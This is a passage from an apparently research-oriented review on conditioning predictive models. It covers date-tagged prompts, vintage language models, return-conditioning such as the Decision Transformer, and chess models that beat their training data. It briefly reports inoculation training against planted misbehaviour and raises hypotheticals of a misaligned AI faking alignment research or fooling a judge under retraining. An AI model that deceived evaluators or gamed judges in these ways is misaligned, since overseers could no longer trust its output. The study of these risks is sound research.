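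Labelling the text instead of removing it would avoid this loss. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) tested a version of this in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on documents in which AI systems misbehave only in a specially marked context, then fine-tuned it on harmful advice under the same mark. When prompts lacked the mark, the model gave harmful advice on 21% of test questions, compared with 49% for a model that had the same fine-tuning but no such documents. The method didn't work reliably at 30 or 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the marked ones also brought back some of the bad behaviour, even without the mark, so this kind of label reduces the labelled text's influence outside the marked context but doesn't eliminate it.

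## Models of the past and prompts dated in the future

A prompt can also carry a date, and part of the 2023 proposal depends on how a model interprets it. Suppose a user heads a page "Alignment Forum, 2050", after a website where researchers post work on AI alignment. The model could forecast how the world might change by 2050 and predict what researchers would be writing by then. It could instead predict a page that someone wrote today and dated 2050, such as a short story or a joke. The user wants the forecast because it might contain ideas that nobody has had yet.

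The training data mostly supports reading a prompt dated in the future as fiction. A model whose data ends in 2026 has never seen a real document from 2050, but it has seen plenty of text that mentions the year. Older text also mentions future years. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) searched a large collection of Polish print from 1800 to 1918 for later dates, hoping to find modern documents included by mistake. Some of the documents with later dates did belong in the collection, including a 1908 loan with payments running until 1968 and a 1905 comic story set in 1953. A model trained on this collection would have good reason to treat a page dated 1953 as fiction.

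The model's "camera", meaning what it has learned about how its data was collected, matters too. If it has learned that collection stopped for good on a certain day, it can't treat a page dated 2050 as really from that year. A less rigid model might allow for later text, since its training data already covers many years and developers often train existing models further on newer documents.

### Tests with future dates

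The 2023 proposal reports some informal tests of this, in which text-davinci-002 was shown excerpts from newspaper articles under various dates and asked whether they were authentic. The model often rejected an excerpt dated after 2022 that it had accepted under an earlier date, even when nothing else in the text indicated the date. This might suggest that it treated text from the future as fiction. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of success in the midterm elections in years without midterms, and one of snow in New York in July, so it can't have been checking dates very carefully.

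Researchers who asked GPT-3.5 for text from the future found that it tended to use "today" to mean the present. They concluded, with little confidence, that current models mostly describe a different present instead of forecasting the future.

In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of small chat models with a knowledge cutoff for each year from 1999 to 2024. To check that the models had not learned facts from after their cutoffs, they gave each one a list of three US presidents with the years they took office, followed by a later year and a blank. No model correctly named a president elected after its cutoff.

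The model with a 2005 cutoff wrongly filled in George W. Bush for 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025, although the 2009 prompt already listed him as the previous president. Four models with cutoffs from 2010 to 2013 chose Bill Gates for 2021. Nobody in 2005 could have been confident that Barack Obama would win, but repeating Bush, who couldn't run again, was probably a failure of forecasting. These models seem to have continued the list with a familiar name rather than making a forecast or telling a story about the future.

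### An unlikely present or an uncertain future

A model that only predicts the present is less useful, because it will predict failure at any task that nobody alive today could do. It can also be more dangerous. A full solution to the alignment problem is much less likely to appear this year than by 2050, so one dated this year is more likely to have been written by a misaligned AI.

Suppose people have a one-in-a-million chance of solving the problem this year and a one-in-ten chance of solving it by 2050. If the model gives a misaligned AI a 1-in-10,000 chance of existing now and a 1-in-100 chance of existing by 2050, changing the prompt's date from this year to 2050 lowers the risk that this AI wrote the solution from 99% to about 9%. But a later date also gives someone more time to build such an AI. If its chance of existing by 2050 is one in two, the risk is still about 91%. The 2023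 proposal leaves open whether the present or the future is the better choice, which seems right, since the answer depends on how the two chances grow.

Developers could also make the present event less surprising to the model by removing training data that makes the event seem implausible. However, the model might detect the gap and start predicting what the developers' filter lets through.

### Training in date order and tagging documents

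Developers could teach a model to forecast by training it on documents in date order, starting with the oldest. At every step the model would have seen only earlier text and would have to predict later text, so a prompt dated just after the last training document would pose the same kind of task as the next batch of documents.

Long jumps in time are hard to train for. If the documents follow one another closely, the model only practises predicting minutes or days ahead. Developers could leave long gaps between documents, but then the model would have very few examples to learn from. A jump from 2026 to 2050 would need a gap of 24 years, and the web has existed for less than twice that long. A model that reliably predicts a day ahead might still be a good starting point for predicting further. Kocur cites Lazaridou and colleagues, who found that language models get worse on text from after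 their training period and that making them larger doesn't solve this by itself.

The proposal's date and address tags for spotting parody could also help here, because a user can write one for a future page from a reliable site. Suppose a model assigns odds of a hundred to one that a page headed "2050" is present-day fiction rather than a real page from 2050. If present-day pages carry a false 2050 tag only one time in 100,000, adding the tag changes the odds to a thousand to one in favour of a real page. If they carry a false tag one time in a hundred, the odds are only even. No tag will help if the model assigns zero probability to its data including anything from 2050.

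This is why the tags in training have to be genuine. Users can still put false tags in their prompts, as long as the model has learned to predict the training data rather than the prompts people write later.

Some evidence suggests that models can use dates. Kocur describes work by Dhingra and colleagues, who gave a model dates so that users could ask for facts as they stood at a particular time. But a model can learn which facts go with 2015 from documents written that year, and no documents from 2050 exist yet. Success with past dates therefore doesn't show that a future date would produce a forecast.

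Keeping the date tags accurate is also difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) found in *A Language Model from 1913* that library records date some journals by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s can carry a date before 1913. Kocur found 13 scans of modern editions in the Polish collection, none of which had been flagged by the archive's date field.

Dates on web pages are also unreliable. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) had three language models forecast events using a web search restricted to pages from before a chosen date. They split each model's explanation into claims and weighted each claim by how much it affected the forecast. On questions about events after the models' training had ended, claims containing facts from after the chosen date made up 17% to 18.5% of the total weight. These facts must have come from the search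 results, because the models couldn't have learned them in training. Pages can carry wrong dates, and people edit pages after publication. A developer who tagged ordinary web pages automatically would probably give the model many examples of newer text with old tags.

### Training only on the past

Developers could give up on predicting the future and train only on text from before powerful AI was a serious possibility. Users would then ask about the period between the end of the data and the present. This lowers the probability the model assigns to a misaligned AI already existing, because that probability depends on how likely one was at the end of the data. It also reduces the risk of self-fulfilling predictions, since a prediction about last year can't change last year. This second benefit requires the model to account for being run after the period it is predicting.

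A model trained on all available text would be more capable, but its recent data could contradict a prompt that describes a different past. For example, a user might describe a nuclear war in 2020 to a model trained on data up to 2022, which includes two years of text in which no such war took place. The model may predict what would have followed the war, as the user intends, but it may also treat the description as fiction or as the work of an AI that has tampered with the record. The war would be a much more ordinary condition for a model whose data ended in 2019, because nothing in that data would contradict it.

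Even then, the model may have evidence that someone built it in those later years. If it treats this as fixed, it may predict only histories that lead to its own creation, and so to the powerful AI that the user wants to exclude. Its size and design might also give it evidence about those years.

The main drawback of an early cutoff is losing all later data. The 2023 proposal includes collecting datasets now, large enough to train good models years later. Researchers have already trained models with much earlier cutoffs, mostly to study history or to test how well models generalise. These "vintage" models show how well developers can keep later facts out and how much ability the models lose.

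### talkie and TypewriterLM

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with a cutoff of 1913. They trained it for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens, nearly all from books in Harvard's library.

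To test talkie's predictions of the future, Levine and colleagues measured its log loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from a *New York Times* feature. They measured the loss in bits per byte of text (one byte is about one letter of English), and a higher loss means the model gave the text a lower probability. The loss rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

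Luo and colleagues ran a similar test with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. Each vintage model's surprise began to rise for events dated shortly before its cutoff and was higher for events after it. For Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, surprise was about the same for events from every period. The early rise probably occurs because people keep writing about an event for decades, so a collection that ends in 1913 contains less about 1910 than about 1810.

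These results show that the models distinguish past from future, but not that they can forecast. A description of a television broadcast from 1960 would be improbable under talkie partly because of its vocabulary, even if the model had predicted the event. Kocur measured the effect of vocabulary alone by putting older and newer words into matching sentences. For the largest of Kocur's Polish models, the surprisal of words from after 1918 was about 3.1 bits per byte higher than that of words from the period, while modern models showed no such gap. A better test of forecasting would describe several possible outcomes in the language of 1930 and compare the probabilities talkie assigns to them.

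### Later facts that got in

Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents containing words or phrases from after 1930, but it missed some. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie had clearly learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and his New Deal laws. The released model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

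Luo and colleagues tested for leaks by asking about 1,744 events and having a modern model grade the answers. The looser of two standards required an answer to add correct information beyond the question, and the stricter one also required the right year. The table shows the results for the two chat versions.

| Model | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events before the cutoff, loose | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, loose |
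|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The leaks look tiny, but questions can detect a leaked fact only if the model can reproduce it. TypewriterLM gave strictly correct answers about only 6% of the events its training data could properly cover, so that data may also include many later events that the model can't reproduce. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals with misleading dates. Questions about famous events would also miss the leaks that matter most for safety, such as a few pages about modern AI.

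Post-training can introduce modern influences into a model of the past. Levine and colleagues built talkie's first training dialogues from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers and Claude Opus 4.6 to produce practice conversations. After this training, the smaller version wrote in listicles. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made of words from a passage written before 1913, plus a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Someone who wants a predictor of human authors can avoid the problem by using the base model.

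### What an early cutoff costs

All of talkie's data began on paper, and software had to turn scans of the pages into text. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. Newer software based on AI models makes fewer mistakes but sometimes adds invented modern facts to old documents, so the team is building its own transcription system.

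Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation. On standard tests, talkie did worse than its twin, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. They suspect that bad scans and the different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap.

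Luo and colleagues compared the vintage models with two modern ones, GPT-2 XL from 2019 and the much newer Qwen3-4B. One test consists of easy school science questions. In another, the model has to give the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and Luo and colleagues rewrote some of these scenes in old-fashioned prose.

| Base model | Parameters | Science questions | Scenes in modern prose | Scenes in older prose |
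|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 43% | 36% | 40% |
| talkie | 13 billion | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.55 billion | 51% | 48% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 77% | 66% | 54% |

Qwen3-4B led talkie by 15 points on the modern scenes but by only 2 on the older ones. So part of the apparent weakness of vintage models comes from tests written in English that is rare in their training data. Still, talkie needed 13 billion parameters to do about as well as GPT-2 XL. That performance is far below what a predictor would need to be useful for research.

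Levine and colleagues also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. They showed vintage models a few example Python programs, gave them new problems, and counted a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts worked. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than modern models of the same design, but larger vintage models did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct program was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example.

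The best of these programs decodes a cipher. The prompt contained a function that shifts each letter forward by five places, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, but with 100 attempts and only one character to change, it could also have found the answer through small random edits. The result does show that examples in a prompt can get a model to do something its training text never described, though so far only in very simple cases.

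In April 2026 the team planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 that summer. They estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT. The talkie-lm page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists only the base model, its chat version and the modern twin, all with 13 billion parameters. The team doesn't seem to have released anything larger.

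A developer who wanted past-only training for safety could set the cutoff a few years before the spread of AI-written text instead of at 1930. This would leave far more data, most of it already digital. The yearly models of He and colleagues give a rough idea of the performance lost. In head-to-head comparisons with a small modern chat model, the 1999 version won about 13% of the time and the 2024 version about 17%. The modern model had trained on about 31 times as much text. At this scale, the cutoff date mattered much less than the shortage of carefully dated text. A recent cutoff would still exclude several years of alignment research, which the model would need to predict good work in the field.

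### Telling a modern model to forget

Instructing an ordinary model to ignore everything after a certain date would be much cheaper than training a "vintage" model only on text from the past. The main difference, Kocur points out, is that a vintage model has no later knowledge to suppress. An ideal predictor wouldn't need to suppress anything either, since it would accurately model what a writer in 1910 could and couldn't have known. Real models fall short of this. When Kocur prompted models with Polish text from before 1918, the vintage models continued in the old spelling, but modern base models kept to it only part of the time.

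*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested direct instructions to answer from a past date on GPT-4o and two open models, Llama 3.3 70B and gpt-oss-120b. On yes-or-no questions about events, the models answered as if they didn't know the later facts 65% to 81% of the time. They did worse when a later event affected the answer without appearing in the question, choosing the right answer only 39% to 62% of the time. For example, a model told that it is January 2020 might be asked when the next Olympic Games will take place, and have to answer without using its knowledge of the pandemic.

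Asking for step-by-step reasoning often made this worse. GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions fell from about 51% to 25%, perhaps because the reasoning brought up facts the model was supposed to ignore. Success rose to between 59% and 70% when the models first restated the cutoff in a sentence and then briefly recalled relevant facts from before it.

In a second test, Asai and colleagues asked Llama whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. A plain instruction worked 72% of the time, and the two-step prompt almost 90%. But the right answer was always "no", so a model that had just become more likely to say "no" would also have scored well.

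The indirect questions better indicate how a model would handle an invented past. A prompt about a nuclear war in 2020 contradicts nearly everything the model has read about 2021, and the model would have to leave all of it out while predicting years of research, even though most of those facts would never be mentioned by name. These tests used post-trained models that are no longer the best available, so newer ones may do better, but a 70% success rate on single questions is far below what this task would require.

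Forecasting tests seem more encouraging but are inconclusive. When Zhang and colleagues only told models to reason from a certain date, without web search, later facts carried 1% to 5% of the weight in the models' explanations. The figure was 0.2% to 0.6% on questions whose answers the models couldn't have known, so most of the difference probably comes from real memories. Having the models review their own work reduced the leaks further, but their forecasts stayed about as accurate. The leaked facts may have mattered little, or the models may have kept using them without mentioning them. The method can't distinguish these cases because it examines only the models' written explanations.

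## The Decision Transformer: choosing actions by conditioning on success

A prompt can also state an outcome. A user who wants a good plan might tell the model that the project succeeded, then have it predict the plan. This is hard to study in ordinary text because nobody knows how often most kinds of plan work. It is easier to study with games and simulated robots, where every recorded attempt has a score. Researchers have trained models on these records, then had them predict the actions that would appear in a high-scoring one. They call this return-conditioning, where "return" means the total score.

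### The score as an input

In reinforcement learning, a system typically learns to estimate how much reward its actions will bring, and uses the estimates to choose between them. *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed making the reward an input instead. The network receives its current observations and a command to get a certain amount of reward within a certain time, and outputs an action. It learns from its own past behaviour. For any two moments in a run, what it did between them is an example of how to get the reward that arrived in that time, even if it got that reward by accident. A run of 1,000 steps therefore provides about half a million examples. The network can then receive commands to get more reward than it ever has, and its attempts become further training data.

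In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied a similar idea to a transformer that learns from a fixed set of records. They wrote each step of a record as the remaining score (the total reward still to come), the state of the game and the player's action, in that order. If the rewards in a three-step record are 0, 3 and 2, the remaining scores are 5, 5 and 2, and the record reads: 5, first state, first action; 5, second state, second action; 2, third state, third action.

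The model learns to predict each action from the remaining score, the current state and the most recent steps. For discrete actions (such as joystick moves) it is trained with log loss, as language models are, and for continuous ones (such as the force on a robot's joint) with squared error. Chen and colleagues found that also training the model to predict states and scores didn't improve its performance.

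The user gives the model the starting state and a target, such as an expert's score. The model outputs an action, and the game returns a reward and a new state. Software subtracts the reward from the target, and the cycle repeats with the new state and the reduced target. The target works much like a prompt, and choosing it can take some skill. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that choosing the target adds considerably to the tuning required when nobody knows the right value.

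### Results on games and simulated robots

One of Chen and colleagues' tests shows how much conditioning can achieve. The player starts in a room with a key, passes through an empty room, and reaches a room with a door. Reaching the door earns a reward only if the player picked up the key. The training data consisted of 10,000 records of random play, which succeeds about 3% of the time. A model trained to imitate these records succeeded 1.6% of the time. The Decision Transformer, given success as its target, succeeded 94.6% of the time, although none of its training data came from a competent player.

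The Decision Transformer's results on standard benchmarks were strong in 2021 for such a simple method. Its main competitor was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which estimates the future reward of each action. On simulated walking and running robots, where an expert scores 100, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL. On Atari, the Decision Transformer roughly matched or beat CQL in three of four games and did much worse in the fourth.

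A simpler method often does as well. It trains a network to imitate only the best records. In the key-and-door test, imitating only the successful records worked 95.1% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that this method also matched the Decision Transformer on the robot data, but did much worse on Atari, because data were scarce there and it discarded most of them.

In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) repeated the comparison on robot tasks where the score arrives only at the end. Imitating the best 10% of records beat the Decision Transformer on seven of nine datasets, with a network half the size and about a third of the training time. Imitation averaged 78 and the Decision Transformer 75, a small gap given how much results varied between runs. Still, the more complicated method is hard to justify if it doesn't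 perform better. The paper's explanation is that when the only reward comes at the end, the target just identifies which records are good.

### Why conditioning on a high score selects for luck

With unlimited data, the probability of each action follows from Bayes' rule. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write it as

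$$P(a \mid s, g) = P(a \mid s) \times \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

Here $P(a \mid s)$ is how often players in the data take action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(g \mid s, a)$ is how often the score $g$ follows when they do. The denominator is the same for every action, so the model chooses each action with probability proportional to its frequency in the data times its chance of yielding exactly the target score. The action's average score doesn't appear in the formula.

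Suppose players choose equally often between a safe action that always gives a reward of 5 and a gamble that gives 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The gamble's average reward is 1. If the target is 10, the safe action gets a weight of 0.5 × 0 = 0 and the gamble gets 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. After rescaling the weights to sum to 1, the model gambles every time.

| Condition | Chance of the safe action | Chance of the gamble | Average score |
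|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Score of exactly 10 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Score of exactly 5 | 100% | 0% | 5 |
| Score of at least 5 | 91% | 9% | 4.6 |

Asking for the best score in the data gives a worse result than copying the players without any condition. The model correctly predicts the gamble, because every record with a score of 10 contains it, but using that prediction as advice is a mistake.

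In this example a more modest target solves the problem, but sometimes no target does. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a case in which the only scores are 0 and 1. With one choice of numbers, players take a good action 10% of the time and win 90% of those games, and they take a bad action the other 90% of the time and win 10% of those games. Wins with each action make up 9% of all games, so a model conditioned on winning picks each action half the time and wins 50% of its games. That is much better than the players' 18%, but well short of the 90% it would win by always taking the good action.

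More data wouldn't help in either example, since the formula already assumes an unlimited amount. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, point out that this problem didn't show up in the usual benchmarks because their games and simulated robots involve very little chance. In such a setting, a sequence of actions that worked once will probably work again.

### Conditioning on an average instead

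Paster and colleagues built three tests that do involve chance. In the simplest, one action always scores 1, and another scores 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because its losses are large. A model asked for a score of 1 takes the second action a third of the time. They also proved that a model trained this way can reliably reach a target only if knowing the target was reached gives no extra information about how chance events turned out. A score of 10 in the earlier example does not meet this condition, because it shows that the gamble succeeded.

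Their remedy, ESPER, sorts the records into groups of similar records and replaces each record's score with its group's average. To form the groups, one network is trained to predict the game's next state using a record's group label, while another is trained to assign the groups so that the label doesn't help with this prediction. The label must still help predict the player's actions, so the groups separate records by how the player acted rather than by luck. ESPER then trains a model to predict actions given the group's average score. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, every record of the gamble would be given a score of 1, even those that originally scored 10.

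In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where the player wins by making a 128 tile, the Decision Transformer won at most 57% of the time and ESPER won 81%. Giving the Decision Transformer 20 times as much data made no difference. Both methods also played Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes neglected the rightmost column. Part of the training data came from a player who always used that column, so some of the recorded wins depended on the opponent's lapses. ESPER's average score was 0.99, where 1 means winning every game. The paper gives inconsistent scores for the Decision Transformer, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text, but both are lower than ESPER's.

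Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands when the environment is random, and warned about "a few lucky past experiences". ESPER adds a way to estimate the averages in complicated games. It needs a fairly good model of how the game responds to actions, and its training can be sensitive to settings.

### When the method provably works

Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved a guarantee for return-conditioning that depends on how random the environment is and how common the target is in the data. Let $H$ be the number of steps, each worth at most one point. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that any action has something other than its usual result, and let $\alpha$ be the smallest chance, over the possible starting states, that a record in the data reaches the target. If the target also falls by each reward received, as it does in the Decision Transformer, then

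$$\text{target} - \text{average score achieved} \le \epsilon \left( \frac{1}{\alpha} + 2 \right) H^2.$$

For example, in a ten-step game with a maximum score of 10, actions might have an unusual result one time in a thousand. If a tenth of the records reach the target, the model falls short of it by at most 1.2 points. If only one record in a thousand reaches it, the formula gives a limit of about 100 points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the maximum score. If chance plays no part, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model reaches the target exactly, provided that the data are unlimited and include records that reach it.

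Limited data cause trouble even when luck isn't a factor. In one of the experiments, a point moves around a plane, earning a reward in a goal region and a penalty in the larger ring around it. The data came from a random walk, which usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so hardly any records had a positive score. The return-conditioned models never learned to get one.

These models also can't, in general, combine the good parts of different records, an ability researchers call stitching. Suppose that some records show a route from A to B and others show a route from B to C, but none go from A to C. A method that estimates values can learn that B is valuable because it leads to C, and then that going from A to B is worthwhile. A return-conditioned model would need records that go all the way from A to C, and there aren't any. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026)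 treats the lack of stitching as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

### Treating its own choices as evidence

The DeepMind report with the prize and the frog describes a related error, in which a model takes its own action as a sign of what an expert knew. Ortega and colleagues argue that conditioning on a goal can cause the same error. A recorded score is evidence about hidden facts that helped produce it, such as which box held the prize. A target typed in by a user only states what the user wants, so a model that treats it as a recorded score will infer facts that nobody has observed. In the gamble example, it would predict that the gamble is certain to pay 10.

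They also tested what happens when the error repeats over many steps. Their game has five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The model had learned from a player who knew the best machine and chose it 60% of the time. In one run of 20 rounds, the model started with machine 3 and then played it in 18 of the next 19 rounds, winning only five times. Each choice looked like further evidence that an expert preferred machine 3. When the researchers made the model treat only the payouts as evidence, and not its own choices, it was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs shown.

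This correction is hard to learn from recordings alone. Training it requires an expert to say what they would have done after each of the model's own actions, but a recording shows only what followed the expert's actions. Ortega and colleagues describe this as an open problem, though they expect the error to matter little when the model's observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

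In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tested a different remedy, retraining the model on its own attempts. Their game is a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the correct settings never change, and the other five are random each time. The training records came from experts who knew the whole code, so the lock always opened as soon as they set the last switch. A model trained on these records can't predict the five random settings, but it still predicts that the lock will open once it has set the last switch.

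The researchers then retrained the model on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. Their measure of its false confidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18, as the model learned that its own guesses often fail. Its success rate hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, which makes sense because retraining can't reveal a random code.

### Expecting to play badly later

Douglas and colleagues also describe predictor-policy incoherence, a failure that involves no hidden facts about the world. In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. The best strategy is to play three diamonds.

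Suppose the data come from players who choose at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because they have to play two more diamonds by luck. Those who start with a heart win half the time. So two thirds of the winners started with a heart, and a model conditioned on winning will also start with a heart two thirds of the time. If the model did start with a diamond, it would always play the other two, since every winner who started with a diamond did so. It still favors hearts because the random players who started with a diamond usually failed to play the other two.

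Retraining fixes this too. The researchers have the conditioned model play the game many times, train it to predict its own play, and condition on winning again. Starting with a diamond now looks better, because the players in the new data follow it up correctly. In this game, the odds of starting with a diamond double with each round of retraining.

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
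| Random players | 50% | 38% |
| Model conditioned on winning | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues proved that this process converges on an optimal strategy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, as long as the first model gives every action some probability. They tested it on noughts and crosses against an opponent who plays at random. The first model learned from all 255,168 possible games. With draws counted as half a win, it scored 0.57 without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on winning, moving first in both cases. One round of retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised the conditioned score to 0.82, and a second round raised it to 0.83, which is still lower than a careful child would score against such an opponent.

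Retraining also reduces the effect of luck when the only outcomes are winning and losing. In the example where a good action wins 90% of the time but players rarely take it, one more round raises the model's chance of choosing it from 50% to 90%. But retraining makes the target more likely, which doesn't always raise the average score. If the target is still a score of 10, the model that gambles every time will keep gambling however often developers retrain it, because no other action ever scores 10.

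This remedy creates a serious problem for careful conditioning. The 2023 proposal relies on a model that predicts what people would write. Each round of retraining shifts the model towards predicting its own successful attempts instead, and after enough rounds it becomes an agent optimised for whatever signal counted as success. If that signal is a judge's approval, retraining will also favour outputs that fool the judge. Douglas and colleagues point out that common post-training methods involve training on a model's own outputs, and suggest that this may be one reason those methods make models more capable. They also propose deliberately leaving the two failures uncorrected to limit what a simulated agent can do, though they haven't tested this.

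### Return-conditioning in 2026

Researchers still publish new versions of the Decision Transformer, but the original is no longer a leading method. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the original's problems with luck and limited data as established facts. Many of the newer versions change what the model conditions on. *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* (2026) found that giving the model the whole history of remaining scores is unnecessary and worsens performance. *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews versions that condition on future states or on demonstrations of the task. Other versions add estimates of each action's value, which the original did not use.

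*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot control model from the company Physical Intelligence that conditions on such an estimate. A separate network predicts how long the robot will take to finish its task from any given moment. The developers use these predictions to work out whether each recorded action left the robot better or worse off than expected, and they label the action accordingly. They train the control model on all the actions, good and bad, and then ask it for actions with the "better" label.

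In the earlier example, the average over both actions is 3, so the safe action is 2 better than expected and the gamble is 2 worse. A model conditioned on "better" actions would always choose the safe action. Luck will still have some effect on the estimates for a real robot, because they depend partly on what happened just after the action.

The robots then practise, people correct some of their mistakes, and the developers repeat the training with the new data. So the method combines conditioning on an estimated average with retraining on the model's own behaviour. On some of the hardest tasks it more than doubled the rate of completed work and roughly halved the failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Conditioning can be part of a very capable system, but this system is very different from a pure predictor of recorded behaviour.

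### Asking a language model for a plan that worked

The same formula applies to text. If a prompt includes a report that a plan succeeded, an ideal predictor weights each kind of plan by how common it is and how often such a report accompanies it. Suppose the prompt introduces the memoir of an investor who turned a small sum into a fortune within a year. Hardly anyone does this with a diversified portfolio, so the predicted memoir will probably describe one enormous bet. The text may accurately predict such a memoir and still be terrible advice.

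Text adds a problem the games don't have, because a prompt can only condition on a *report* of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all plans are careful and work 60% of the time, and their authors report only real successes. The other half are careless and work 20% of the time, but their authors report success 90% of the time, whether or not the plan worked.

| Condition | Share of careful plans | Chance that the plan works for the user |
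|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 40% |
| The plan really succeeded | 75% | 50% |
| The author reports success | 40% | 36% |

Here, asking for a plan with a reported success is worse than asking for a plan without that condition. The studies of return-conditioning don't cover this case, because their scores were always genuine. A misaligned AI could also produce an impressive report.

The errors about a model's own actions probably carry over. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses who wrote a research paper and then builds on the guess, much as the fast-food assistant did with its menu. Incoherence might also make a model too cautious. When asked for a successful proof, it may avoid an approach with ten difficult steps because most people who tried it made a mistake, even if the model would get every step right. But the experiments used small models and simple games, and we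 don't yet know how much either failure affects large language models.

Luck matters much less for some kinds of work, such as writing proofs and programs. A correct proof stays correct, and a program that passes a fixed set of tests will usually pass them again, so these tasks come close to the near-certainty that Brandfonbrener and colleagues' guarantee requires. The guarantee also requires the target to be reasonably common in the data, and solutions to famous open problems are not. Business strategies, medical treatments and political campaigns depend far more on chance, and people write about the successes more than the failures.

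A user can reduce the effect of luck by asking for an author with a long record of success instead of a single success. Suppose 10% of authors use a method that works 90% of the time and the rest use one that works 10% of the time. After one success, the chance that the author uses the good method is 50%. After three independent successes, it is about 99%. However, only about 7% of authors would succeed three times in a row, compared with 18% who would succeed on a single attempt, so a fabricated record becomes a somewhat more likely explanation. A prompt could also imply that experienced reviewers rated the plan highly before anyone tried it. Reviewers make mistakes, but luck in the plan's outcome can't affect ratings they gave beforehand.

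## Chess models that play better than the games they learned from

Asking a predictive model to write as a better author would only helps if the model is capable of writing that well. Its output could be better than the average author's work in the training data, better than the best author's work, or better than anything yet written on the subject. A good prompt can be enough to achieve the first, because the data contain plenty of above-average work. It is less obvious how a model that learned only to match existing text could achieve the other two. Chess is a good place to start because ratings measure skill on a single scale.

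### Learning from weak players

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, with 50 million parameters, to predict the text of games from the website Lichess. The text listed each game's moves and result, but not the rules, the board positions or the players' ratings. One model trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers then rated the models by having them play the chess program Stockfish, sampling the models' moves at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5.

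The 1000 model reached a rating of about 1450 and the 1300 model about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, where a model nearly always plays its most probable move. A player rated 450 points above an opponent normally scores about 93% against them, so the 1000 model was far better than anyone whose games it had learned from. These two models exceeded the rating caps on their training games only at low temperatures, and the 1500 model didn't exceed its cap at any temperature.

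A model can play better than the weak players it learned from because they make different mistakes. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the others blunder in three different ways, 20% each. At a temperature of 1, a model that has learned these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, like a player picked at random. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results, which raises the best move's probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 3 × 0.04), or about 57%. Near zero, the model almost always plays the best move because it is the most popular, as if the players had voted.

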